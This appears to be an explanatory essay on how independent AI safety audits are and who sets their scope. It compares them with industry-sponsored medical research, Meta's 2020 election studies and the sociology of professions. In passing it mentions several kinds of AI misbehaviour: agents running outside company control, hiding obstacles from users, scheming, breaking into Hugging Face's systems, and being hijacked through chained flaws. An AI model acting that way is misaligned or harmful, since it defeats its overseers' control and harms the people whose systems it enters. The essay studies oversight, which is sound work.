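# The independence of AI safety audits and who chooses what they examine

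## What makes an AI safety audit independent?

In November 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, agreed to let outside safety researchers examine its internal AI models. OpenAI admitted in a footnote to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that the scope agreed with one group, the nonprofit METR, was "less expansive than what METR outlines in their alignment assessment proposal". Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quoted this wording the next day.

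In an AI safety audit, an auditor checks a developer's claims about the dangers of its AI systems, or what it does about those dangers, against a stated standard and using evidence the auditor has examined. Developers are the companies that train the most advanced models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The dangers are mostly severe ones. A model might help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, or it might work against the intentions of the people who built it, which researchers call misalignment. Outsiders can see little of the evidence without the developer's cooperation, because the unreleased models, the training data and the records of internal use are all on the developer's computers. The company being audited therefore usually helps to arrange the audit, so the word "independent" needs some explanation.

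### Who does the testing, and what they test

At one extreme, a developer's own staff test its models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes a common procedure. When researchers find a way a model fails, they often build a fixed set of tasks to elicit the failure, then run it on later models to check for improvement. At the other extreme, a party with no obligations to the developer can test a model that is already on sale, as anyone can. METR regularly works on such models; Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measured how well public models do at tasks relevant to AI research.

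A developer can also hire a contractor to answer its own questions. Outsiders can't always easily recognise contract work. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, joined OpenAI's November programme as an assessor, but its main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi said this looked a lot like contract work.

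Much of what people call independent testing falls between work done under contract to the developer and work done with no connection to it, and one organisation's relationship with a developer can change from one test to the next. METR, for example, tests public models on its own initiative and unreleased ones under confidentiality agreements, so it makes more sense to ask whether a particular engagement is independent than whether METR is. The evaluators with the fewest obligations to the developer also have the least material to examine.

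Evaluating a model is also different from auditing the company that develops it. A model evaluation gives a model tasks and records what it does. In June 2026, METR ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks to estimate how long a task it could finish, measured by the time a skilled person would need. A company audit also examines the people and safeguards around the model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is closer to this kind of audit. It assessed the risk of "rogue deployments", meaning roughly that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI might start running outside the company's control. Testing a model alone can't settle that, because the risk also depends on how closely the company watches its agents. METR also reviews the risk assessments that companies write about themselves. Its June progress report (METR, 2026) lists a review of Anthropic's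 assessment of the risks of automated research. A developer could pass every model evaluation and still fail an audit, for example because it ignored its own rules about when to release a model.

A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a new model, and it includes the results of safety tests. The cards for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models cover, among other things, whether agents bypass explicit refusals of permission and whether they hide from users the obstacles that stopped them finishing a task. System cards are also one place where outsiders' results appear. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) in a survey that it reports outside assessors' findings there "where possible and relevant", and presumably OpenAI judges what is relevant. It used the same words in its submission to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.

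A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) names three categories that the company tracks (biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and two thresholds, High and Critical. A system that reaches High must have sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. To be tracked, a risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI deals with persuasion outside the framework. OpenAI thus chooses the questions when it writes the framework, and an outsider it asks to judge whether a model has reached High in cybersecurity works with OpenAI's category and OpenAI's definition of the threshold. Outside opinion can enter earlier, since OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists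 consultation with external experts among the sources for its risk assessments, along with market analyses, literature reviews and OpenAI's own tests.

### Five points at which independence can fail

An outside evaluator can lose independence at any of these points:

1. Choice of question. Somebody decides which model, which danger, which period and which part of the company the work will cover.
2. Access to evidence. For the GPT-5.6 Sol test, METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards) and the model's raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before it answers. With the final answers alone, METR would have had far less to go on.
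3. Payment and appointment. These can come apart. The nonprofit lab Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI for its part in the November programme, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, but OpenAI pays for the computing and must approve each member of staff whom Transluce sends.
4. Method. The evaluator may bring its own tests or run the developer's.
5. Publication. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's text on GPT-5.6 Sol before it appeared, as METR discloses at the top of it.

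An evaluator can have the access it needs, independent funding, its own methods and the freedom to publish, and still be steered by the choice of question. Suppose the owner of a block of flats asks an engineer to inspect the lifts. She gets every maintenance log and a key to the machine room. The tenants' association picked her and pays her fee, she uses her own instruments, and she posts the full report in the lobby. She correctly finds that the lifts are safe. But the owner asked about the lifts to keep her from examining the fire doors on the fourth floor, which he has known for a year do not close.

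Everything in the report is true and nobody leaned on the engineer. Her honesty governs the step from the evidence to the answer, and the owner did his steering before she had gathered any evidence. The harm comes when a tenant walks past the lobby, sees that an independent engineer has inspected the building, and stops worrying about fire. (The tenants would be no better off if the owner had simply never thought about the doors. His motive matters for how much we blame him, and for how likely the gap is to fall on something important.)

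In November 2025 OpenAI wrote that it sets up independent lab work as open-ended testing, in which outside teams use their own methods to reach a claim about "a particular frontier capability". The teams are free to choose how they test, but only within a capability that someone has already picked.

METR's 2025 review of OpenAI's tests on gpt-oss is a real case with the same structure as the lift example, though without any sign of a bad motive. OpenAI released the gpt-oss models in a form that anyone can download and retrain, so it had studied how dangerous someone with a given level of resources could make them. METR reviewed the methods of that study. METR (2025) records that OpenAI had not asked it to determine whether someone with more resources than OpenAI assumed could make the models dangerous, even by accident. Its example is a biology start-up that retrains a model heavily and then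 publishes the result for others to build on. METR also notes that an earlier version of OpenAI's guidelines for the review had included mitigations (measures to reduce risk) as well as the tests.

METR wrote the gap down, as the engineer could have done, which helps a careful reader a good deal but does not tell them whether the start-up would be dangerous. A limited scope does not prove that anyone steered the audit, since every audit has to stop somewhere and a review of methods that questioned every assumption might never finish. The worry is who sets the limits, whether they have a stake in the answer, and whether readers can see the limits.

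Restrictions on access can also limit which questions an evaluator can answer, even if the scope document doesn't rule any out. For example, an evaluator who isn't allowed to see records of how staff use a model internally cannot determine whether the model has misbehaved in that use. Such a restriction can look like an ordinary security measure.

### The main evaluators, and how outside testing grew

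METR began as ARC Evals, a project of the Alignment Research Center, and became a separate nonprofit under its present name in 2023. Apollo Research looks mainly for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. As its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out, Apollo has also worked with OpenAI to test methods for training scheming out of models, so the company is both its partner and a subject of its evaluations. Transluce studies model behaviour and builds tools for examining it. Redwood Research, another nonprofit, focuses more than METR does on countermeasures against misaligned models, and SecureBio tests for biological dangers.

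The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies, do similar work. Both test OpenAI's models under voluntary agreements, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). A government body does not depend on developers for its budget, but under a voluntary agreement it still needs them to grant early access.

OpenAI says it has supported outside tests of unreleased models since it launched GPT-4 in 2023. Such tests became a regular part of its releases. For o1, in 2024, Apollo tested for scheming and METR tested how well the model worked on its own. For o3, the following year, OpenAI gave early versions and then release candidates to METR, Apollo, the firm Pattern Labs and the two government institutes. The tests also came to cover more subjects, including deception, planning for laboratory work and offensive hacking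 by the time of GPT-5.

Some of this work found security flaws that the developer had missed. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, which helped it learn how the system was built. It later found two new flaws. CAISI at first thought that other protections in the product would stop attackers from using them. Its team then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the attack worked about half the time. This is OpenAI's account of a success in its own programme, so it may not be typical of such projects, but it shows what an outside team can do with decent access and some time.

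In 2026, evaluators began to work inside AI companies. A red-teamer (a tester who plays the attacker) spent three weeks embedded at Anthropic early in the year, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026). In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI at first gave three outside researchers two days on site to investigate, and eventually six in total, according to Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.

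A longer exercise ran from 21 July to 11 August, when METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms. The two researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They were accompanied on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive material from the summary, and the evaluators were not free to disclose that it had done so. In this case the evaluators had closer access but tighter limits on publication than for METR's report on the four companies a few months earlier, which included a statement on how much its redactions mattered.

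After the Hugging Face break-in, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", and the November agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire followed. Meanwhile, people outside the companies have tried to define what such work should involve. For example, AEF-1 is a voluntary standard that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, and the AI Assurance Levels grade audits by how much they can establish.

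### Who should set the questions?

One argument for letting developers choose what an audit examines is that they know the model better. Their staff have watched it train and have read the reports of what went wrong with the last one. An outsider with six weeks could easily spend four of them on a danger the developer ruled out long ago. Good tests are also hard to build from outside. OpenAI reports that models increasingly spot the artificial details that give a test away, and someone who knows how staff really use a model is better placed to make a test look like ordinary work. Companies also fear that evaluators could carry their secrets to rivals. OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluations have no settled standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't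 be enough*, 2026). It had already published, in September, the four areas and seven principles it wanted outside assessors to work to (Constantin, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, 2026).

Critics reply that developers should not choose what their own audits examine, however well they know their systems. A developer has money and reputation at stake in the result. Even an honest developer will tend to ask about failures it has already met, because that is how it builds its tests. OpenAI concedes part of this in its case for the November programme, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, where it hopes assessors will "uncover failures we may not have anticipated". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said in NPR's report that outside researchers need to interview employees for a similar reason, because employees can point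 out what the researchers are missing.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether the party that knows most must also choose what the audit examines. It seems that it need not, since a developer can brief an evaluator fully and then let the evaluator decide what to pursue. The early access that helped CAISI understand ChatGPT Agent was a kind of briefing. The choice can also be shared. Under the November agreement, METR sets its own priorities within a single training run that OpenAI selected. The two sides still dispute who should set the outer limits of an audit, and some mistakes about those limits are harder to notice than others. If an outsider sets them badly, the report will include pages on a danger that turned out to be nothing, and the developer will say so, but if the developer leaves something out, the report may not mention it at all.

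## How can a sponsor shape findings by choosing the question?

When a developer leaves a danger out of an audit, readers may also learn less than they think about the company as a whole. A clean report is reassuring only to the extent that a badly run company would have struggled to get one, and that depends on who chose what the auditor examined.

### A worked example

In this hypothetical example, a company has ten risk areas. It is either bad, with serious faults in three of them, or good, with none. An auditor checks four areas. She catches a real fault 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm. Before the report comes out, a reader thinks the company is as likely to be bad as good.

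Suppose first that the auditor draws her four areas at random from the ten. There are 210 possible draws. A bad company can get a clean report if the draw misses the areas where it has faults, or if the auditor examines those areas but overlooks the faults.

| Faulty areas among the four | Chance of that draw | Chance she misses every fault | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 35/210 = 16.7% | 100% | 16.7% |
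| 1 | 105/210 = 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 2 | 63/210 = 30% | 4% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 7/210 = 3.3% | 0.8% | 0.03% |

The last column adds up to about 28%, which is how often a bad company gets a clean report. A good company always gets one. So among 100 bad companies and 100 good ones, about 128 get clean reports, and about 28 of those are bad. The chance that a company with a clean report is bad is therefore 28/128, or about 22%.

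If companies pick the four areas themselves and know which of their areas are sound, a bad company can choose from its seven sound areas and always get a clean report, just as a good company does. Of 200 clean reports, 100 go to bad companies, so a reader who started with a 50% estimate that a company is bad should still hold that estimate after seeing a clean report.

Even if the auditor caught every fault, a clean report on the company's own selection would still leave the reader's estimate at 50%, whereas a clean report after a random draw would lower it to 14%.

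The report establishes that the four areas the company chose are sound. But a reader who knows how the company chose them should worry more about the other six. Before the audit, each area had a 15% chance of a fault, because there was a 50% chance that the company was bad, and a bad company has faults in three of the ten areas. After the audit, the chance that the company is bad is still 50%, but a bad company's three faults must all lie in the six unexamined areas, so each of those has a 25% chance of a fault.

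A clean report misleads readers who mistake a chosen selection for a random one and put the chance that the company is bad at 22%. Readers who consider the two kinds of selection equally likely should put it at about 39%. Sharing the choice restores some of the information lost when the company chooses every area. If the company names two areas and the auditor randomly draws two more from the remaining eight, a bad company gets a clean report about 47% of the time, and readers who see a clean report should put the chance that the company is bad at about 32%.

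This can happen without bad intent. A company might have spent two years working on six of its ten areas and fixed the faults it found there, leaving three faults in the four areas it has not yet worked on. When the auditor asks where to look, the staff would suggest areas among the six, where they have tests, documents and colleagues who can answer questions. The auditor would find no faults, and the reader should again stay at 50%. The effect is weaker if the company's repairs are unreliable, because the auditor may then catch a fault that the staff missed. OpenAI's practice of building tests from failures it has already met could similarly steer its audits toward areas it has already worked on.

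A company's knowledge can also make an audit much stronger. If a bad company directed the auditor to its three faulty areas and one other, it would get a clean report less than 1% of the time. This is probably the best argument for letting companies choose what auditors examine, but it applies only to companies that want the faults found.

### What sponsors choose to study

Researchers in medicine and public health have studied for decades whether sponsors steer towards safe questions in practice. In *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (2018), Fabbri, Lai and colleagues carried out a scoping review, which maps the existing studies on a subject without pooling them into one estimate. They searched three databases for studies from any field, up to September 2017, and kept only those on the research agenda, the first step of research, where someone defines the purpose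 and frames the questions. They left out studies that dealt only with sponsors' influence on methods, results or conclusions.

A review of industry influence on research agendas covered 36 articles. Nineteen of them compared research topics by sponsor and showed that industry tends to favour research on products, processes and activities that it can sell. The University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018) gives examples from the review. Medical companies tend to fund research on drugs and devices that could earn a lot. Food companies tend to fund research on single nutrients rather than whole diets, which lets them market a manufactured product as healthy because it contains the nutrient.

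Seven more articles drew on internal documents from the tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining industries. The documents show that companies promoted research agendas that supported their policy positions and protected them from lawsuits, and spread those agendas through conferences and committees. In the last ten articles, which used surveys and interviews, researchers were generally aware that a sponsor could influence their priorities. They disagreed about what role industry should have, and their views tended to differ according to whether they accepted its money.

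In a related study of research funded by food companies, about 40% of the projects concerned physical activity and 10% concerned highly processed foods, according to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*. Only Coca-Cola and a research centre run by Mars had disclosed enough for the researchers to analyse, so the figures may not describe the rest of the industry. Each of the exercise studies could be correct, yet a health ministry that read them all would learn very little about soft drinks. *The Science for Profit Model*, an account of how corporations influence science, describes this practice as funding research that may be methodologically sound but is sure to produce "safe" outcomes because of its focus.

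There is better evidence about which topics sponsors choose than about how those choices affect a whole field. Comparing topics doesn't show what researchers would have studied without the sponsor, and a soft-drink maker that pays for exercise research does not stop a university from studying sugar with other funding. The internal documents are more direct evidence of intent, but they come from industries with a lot to defend. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* notes that earlier studies disagree about whether ties to industry have skewed academic agendas, and that researchers in interviews may overlook outside influences on their own work.

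### Biased answers and chosen questions

A sponsor can also get a favourable finding by biasing the answer. Heiss and Freiling (2026), in *Addressing social media platforms’ influence on academic research*, cite an example from medical research, a comparison of studies on whether sugary drinks contribute to overweight and type 2 diabetes. Most industry-sponsored studies reported no effect, while nearly all the independent ones found a link. Both groups of studies addressed much the same question, so the choice of topic can't explain the difference.

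The largest body of evidence mixes the two effects. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a systematic review of medical evidence updated by Lundh and colleagues and published by Cochrane, covers 75 papers that compared drug or device studies by sponsor. Industry-sponsored studies more often found that the sponsor's product worked, with a risk ratio of 1.27 (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37, from 25 papers). At that ratio, if 50 of every 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. For favourable overall conclusions the ratio was 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51, from 29 papers). The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy and low for conclusions. On harms they had only four papers, and the interval, 0.64 to 2.93, was too wide to show whether sponsored studies differed from the others.

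One of their results points to biased answers. Conclusions agreed with the study's own results less often in sponsored studies than in others (risk ratio 0.83, 0.70 to 0.98, from six papers). The sponsored studies' conclusions were more favorable than the reported numbers justified. A careful reader can catch this by comparing the results section with the conclusion.

The difference in efficacy is harder to explain. Lundh and colleagues checked whether sponsored studies used weaker methods. They found no difference in how the studies assigned patients to treatments, tracked those patients or chose which outcomes to report, and the sponsored studies did better on blinding (keeping patients or doctors from knowing who gets which treatment). The reviewers concluded that there is an industry bias that standard assessment tools can't account for.

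The choice of question could account for some of it, since those tools assess how well a study answered its question and mostly don't assess the question itself. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* lists the framing of the question among the ways money can influence a study with sound methods, along with how the researchers actually ran the study and whether they reported it in full. Companies may also fund trials of products that already look promising, which would produce more favourable results without any distortion. The Cochrane review does not separate these explanations.

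Flacco, Manzoli and colleagues (2015), in *Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored*, analysed 319 trials that compared one treatment directly with another, taken from a random sample of those published in 2011. Companies funded 182 of them, which enrolled 82% of all the patients. Only three of the 182 were what the researchers called truly antagonistic comparisons, so doctors could learn little from these trials about which of two rival companies' drugs was better.

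Sponsored trials also more often used a noninferiority or equivalence design. A noninferiority trial tests whether a new treatment is at most slightly worse than an existing one, which is easier to show than that it is better. Flacco and colleagues found that 55 of the 57 industry-funded trials with these designs (96%) favoured the sponsor. There can be good reasons to use such a design, for instance if the new drug is cheaper or easier to take. But a sponsor that can predict the result this reliably learns very little from the trial, and readers may take the result as stronger evidence for the drug than it is.

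A statement of who paid for a study does not show readers who chose the comparison. Lisa Bero, who co-wrote both the agenda review and the Cochrane review, argued in the University of Sydney account that disclosure policies should cover industry's role in shaping research questions and promoting some over others.

### Meta's 2020 election studies

Researchers who distrust a company's drug trial can often run their own. Heiss and Freiling point out that social media is different because the platforms exclusively control much of the data, which gives them influence over the research even when they don't pay the researchers. The best-documented case is a set of studies of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US presidential election.

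Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, designed the studies with outside academics. Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academics and selected 15 more. The team settled on four topics after initial meetings with Meta. The Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram* lists them as political polarization, political participation, knowledge and misperceptions, and trust in democratic institutions.

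The project centered on experiments with users who had agreed to take part. Some stopped using the platforms for a time. Others saw posts in reverse chronological order instead of the order set by Meta's algorithm, saw no reshared posts, or saw less from sources that shared their politics. The researchers surveyed participants repeatedly and combined the answers with data from the platforms. They registered their hypotheses and plans in advance so that nobody could quietly drop an unwelcome result. They planned 16 or 17 papers.

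*Science* and *Nature* published the first four papers in July 2023. The changes altered what people saw but had little or no measurable effect on polarization or political attitudes. People who saw no reshared posts knew less about the news afterward.

The academics who worked with Meta on the study had more control than is usual in sponsored research. They settled any disagreements with Meta about methods and had the final say on the design, the interpretation of the analyses and the framing of the papers. An outside academic was the lead author of every paper. Meta covered the costs of the study, but the academics took no money from the company. They also appointed an observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin-Madison, who spent more than 500 hours watching 350 meetings over three years and conducted 41 interviews.

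In "Independence by Permission" (*Science*, 2023), Wagner judged the studies from the Meta 2020 US election research partnership rigorous, transparent and trustworthy. But he argued that the project was not a model for future work with industry, because the academics had "independence by permission from Meta". He discussed this verdict with Hendrix (2023) in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. The University of Wisconsin-Madison also quotes him as saying that "Meta set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers."

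His account shows several ways Meta did this. Some academics wanted to invent new versions of the feed and test whether these reduced polarization or helped people tell true claims from false ones, but Meta refused. The researchers could therefore test the effects of removing or rearranging parts of Facebook, but not whether a differently designed Facebook would do less harm. Meta could also refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds, and the academics never had the raw data on their own computers. They sent or checked code, and sometimes watched Meta's researchers run analyses on a shared screen.

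Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything else. In one episode he describes, a team of academics asked for data on who follows whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the paper, an academic said it was a pity that they'd had no network data. A Meta researcher replied that they could have used network data, and that another paper in the project was using a different kind. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding. Either way, the academics got a true answer to the question they asked, but didn't know enough about Meta's data to ask a better one.

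The order of the papers mattered too. Meta's researchers told Wagner that they expected the feed experiments to show the smallest effects, and they recommended finishing those first, so the first headlines were good for Meta. Wagner also gives an innocent explanation: experiments are quicker to analyse than studies that combine several sources of data, and leading journals like them. The academics agreed to the order, but they could have started with a broad description of what information circulated on Facebook. That study was a much larger job, and its lead author needed the publication for a tenure case.

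Meta described the arrangement differently. In *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media*, Clegg (2023), writing as the company's president of global affairs, said that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout". He noted that Meta did not pay them and had no authority to restrict their findings. He quoted Wagner's summary of the results but not his criticism of the arrangement. Clegg's account is compatible with what Wagner observed, because Clegg was describing the academics' freedom in answering questions, while Wagner objected mainly to the limits on which questions they could ask and which data they could use.

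Clegg also wrote that the papers added to evidence that key features of Meta's platforms "alone" do not cause harmful polarization. Some of the academics and *Science* objected to Meta's account of the findings. Stroud and Tucker had stopped Meta from releasing Clegg's statement before the papers came out. Wagner thought the statement went beyond the evidence and that no serious researcher had claimed social media was the sole cause of polarization. The feed experiments lasted three months at the height of a campaign, which he considered probably the least likely time for polarization to fall. They provide little evidence about how a decade of Facebook affected American politics.

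Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?* (2023) reports that academics on the project found the access hugely valuable but warned against building future collaborations on the same terms. Without Meta, they could not have run experiments on the platforms at this scale. The University of Wisconsin-Madison's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape political views* reports Wagner's view that Meta mostly kept its promises.

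In 2024, five social scientists wrote to *Science* about a further problem with the study of Facebook's feed algorithm. They pointed out that Meta had made temporary emergency changes to the algorithm after the election to limit misinformation about voter fraud, and that the study had not accounted for them (Jackson 2024, *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*). The experiment compared a chronological feed with Facebook's normal one, so these changes affected the comparison. According to Heiss and Freiling, the researchers who ran the study accepted that the changes could have influenced the results. Meta had a good reason to make the changes and may not have had the study in mind. Pre-registration could not have prevented the problem, because it commits researchers to a plan but leaves the company free to change the product.

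Later papers give some reason to doubt that Meta simply put the harmless results first. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* describes another experiment from the project, in which participants saw no political advertisements for six weeks before the election. The researchers again found no detectable effect on knowledge, polarization or turnout. Perhaps these features have only small effects over a few weeks. No one yet knows what the academics might have found with the feeds they weren't allowed to build.

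### How far this applies to AI audits

The 27% difference from the Cochrane review should not be applied to AI audits. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* counts more than 8,000 trials compared in the papers behind that review. Many of those trials had similar outcomes and no company funding. Outside audits of AI developers are few and differ a lot. Those that examine unreleased models or internal records also need the developer's cooperation, so there is no obvious group of unsponsored audits to compare them with.

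AI developers may also have different incentives from drug companies. Both gain from favourable findings, but an AI developer has a strong reason to find some faults before release, particularly those that would let an attacker into its product, like the two that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. A developer might therefore direct auditors towards weaknesses in its security and away from weaknesses in, say, how it applies its own release rules. We can't infer how often either happens from studies of drugs and soft drinks.

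The Meta case shows that capable researchers can do honest work within limits that a company sets. But it is only one project, and nobody repeated it with academics who had free access to the data. It also concerned a product's effects on voters, where finding nothing suited the company, whereas an AI audit that finds nothing could leave the developer exposed to a fault the audit missed.

The result of the worked example depends most on how much more often serious faults lie outside the chosen areas than inside them, which none of these studies measured for AI. Counting the topics of developers' own publications can show which areas get little attention, but not whether those areas contain the faults, and the experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, changed how auditors were paid and appointed. A direct test would let developers choose the areas for some audits, draw them at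 random for others, and compare the number of serious faults found.

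## What do sociologists say about professions that study themselves?

No one has yet run such a test on AI developers, but sociologists have long studied the related question of what happens when a whole profession chooses which questions are asked about it. Most of their evidence comes from medicine, where doctors train new doctors, set the standards of treatment and, until a few decades ago, wrote most of the history of medicine. AI developers may not count as a profession, but as with doctors, outsiders find it hard to judge their work without their help.

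### Sociology in medicine and sociology of medicine

In 1957 the American sociologist Robert Straus divided medical sociology into two kinds of work. In sociology in medicine, sociologists work on problems that the medical profession sets, usually with doctors as partners. In sociology of medicine, they study medicine itself, including its organisation, values and rituals.

When patients don't follow their doctors' orders, a sociologist in medicine looks for ways to make them comply, while a sociologist of medicine asks how doctors came to see these patients as a problem. The second sociologist might find that the orders made no sense for someone who works nights. Both can do careful, honest research, perhaps even with the same interviews, but a hospital that commissions only the first kind will learn about the night shifts only by chance.

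Duarte Nunes (2007), in *Straus*, recounts that Straus thought one person would struggle to do both sociology of medicine and sociology in medicine. A sociologist of medicine who identifies too closely with clinical teaching or research may lose objectivity, and a sociologist in medicine who starts to study colleagues risks harming good working relations. He therefore thought people in independent posts outside medical institutions were better placed to study medicine. In practice, they mostly worked in university sociology departments, according to *Medical Sociology*, a short history of the field. He advised sociologists inside medical institutions to act somewhat like chameleons, changing their outward appearance while keeping their basic structure. He warned that a sociologist who insisted on pure sociology at the wrong moment would be misunderstood or ignored.

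An evaluator embedded at an AI company faces the same difficulty. Someone who spends weeks beside a developer's staff, and relies on them to explain the code, has a reason to avoid asking whether they do their jobs well.

Straus's survey of the field was less bleak than his warning. In questionnaires, 110 sociologists reported 135 projects, of which 51, more than a third, dealt with the medical profession or with the organisation and staffing of medicine. Another 42 dealt with how people respond to illness and how doctors could use that knowledge. The remaining 42 concerned mental illness, where Straus found that his distinction did not hold because the sociologists studied psychiatrists as well as psychiatric problems. These counts don't show whether sociologists employed by medical schools chose different topics from the rest.

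Straus was himself an insider who helped set up the University of Kentucky's medical centre and spent most of his career there. Looking back in 1999, he still thought the distinction valid, but believed a sociologist could now work within medicine and study it at the same time. They could even play devil's advocate, particularly if others saw the criticism as constructive rather than noisily hostile. That condition seems to leave doctors a good deal of say over which criticism is heard.

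### Why anyone would let a profession judge itself

In *Licence and Mandate*, Everett Hughes named two things that a successful occupation wins from society. Its licence is permission to do things that others may not, such as performing surgery for a fee. Its mandate is a claim to tell everyone else how to behave, and even how to think, in matters related to the work. A modest mandate gets other people to stand aside while the workers do their job. A doctor's mandate extends much further, to the working conditions of nurses and technicians. According to the historian Schneewind, who uses Hughes's terms, a strong licence includes a monopoly on judging whether colleagues have succeeded.

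The best-known case for a society agreeing to that is still the one Talcott Parsons made in *The Social System* (1951). A patient is ill and frightened and can't tell good treatment from bad, and so would be easy to exploit if doctors and patients each looked after themselves, as businesses and customers do. Doctors therefore accept obligations that a shopkeeper does not have. In the America that Parsons described, they could not advertise, haggle over fees or turn away patients who might not pay, and they had to put the patient's welfare before their own gain.

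Parsons thought that doctors passed up immediate gain because it was in their interest, not because they were better people than businessmen. A doctor who broke the code would lose standing among colleagues, and then lose the referrals and hospital appointments that came with it. He thought that this informal pressure mainly enforced the code and that formal discipline did little. Medical societies rarely used their disciplinary committees. One physician told him why: "Who is going to throw the first stone? We are all vulnerable."

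Parsons saw some sense in this reluctance. Every doctor makes mistakes, some with terrible results, and a formal hearing leaves out the circumstances that would explain them. A doctor who expects to face a clever lawyer may avoid a risky operation that the patient needs. Parsons accepted that the reluctance let some abuse through. He also pointed to surgery, where colleagues watch the operation and the pathology laboratory checks the result. Few other professions expose their work to that much criticism, though it comes only from other professionals because the families stay outside.

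Parsons's later encyclopedia entry *Professions* defines a full profession as an occupation with formal training, skill in applying that training, and some institutional means of making sure that members use their competence in socially responsible ways. So on his view, an occupation can't claim the right to govern itself on expertise alone.

### What doctors did when they saw bad work

Eliot Freidson, in *Medical Personnel*, doubted that the means of control worked very well. He objected that the values Parsons listed apply to any technical trade. People expect a plumber to be competent and not to cheat them, but nobody concludes that plumbers should regulate themselves. Parsons and others had also argued that medical work is too uncertain for strict rules. Freidson replied that medicine rests on more exact knowledge than the other old professions and that much of a doctor's day is routine.

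Eliot Freidson argued that a profession's autonomy lies above all in control over the technical side of its work. Governments differ greatly in how far they control doctors' pay and conditions, but even in Britain's health service and the Soviet Union's, doctors largely decided what counted as scientifically acceptable practice. Doctors therefore judge whether other doctors have done well, and they often rely on personal experience to do so. When Howard Becker and colleagues studied medical students at the University of Kansas, they observed that only someone with more clinical experience could answer an argument based on it. That rules out patients and sociologists, who have none.

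Two studies give some evidence of how doctors used this freedom. Freidson and Buford Rhea studied a large group practice whose specialists depended on one another and so saw part of each other's work. Doctors tended to keep their complaints to themselves. Several might each know one bad thing about a colleague, but they did not pool what they knew unless he offended all of them. The practice could only plead with him or expel him. In a clinic that Mary Goss studied, senior doctors had the right to review case records and give orders, but they very rarely gave orders. Instead they offered advice, which a junior doctor could reject if he could justify his treatment from medical knowledge and his own experience.

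Elsewhere, doctors usually sanctioned a colleague they disapproved of by no longer sending him patients. Freidson called this a boycott, a term he took from two earlier writers on British medicine. A boycott does little to change how the doctor works, because he keeps practicing and eventually finds colleagues with standards like his own. The doctors with the strictest standards no longer see what he does. Over time, a city could end up with separate circles of doctors whose standards differ widely and who know almost nothing about one another. If one of the better circles then studied itself, it could truthfully report finding few problems.

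Freidson called the evidence slender, and it comes from the United States around 1960. Formal checks have grown since then. Britain's medical regulator, for example, has made doctors renew their licences periodically since 2012. But his studies bear on the weakest step in Parsons's argument, the assumption that doctors who see a colleague's bad work tell others about it. A doctor's reputation can't discipline him unless they do, and the doctors Freidson studied mostly kept quiet.

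Reputation also can't correct a mistake that everyone shares. Parsons gives the example of surgeons, who lean towards operating when it is unclear whether they should, because they trained for it and feel useful doing it. The patient and the family usually want something done too. Parsons observed that hardly anyone notices this bias, since it hurts no obvious group that would protest. If surgeons designed a review, they might check carefully whether each operation was done well but never ask how many of the patients should not have had surgery.

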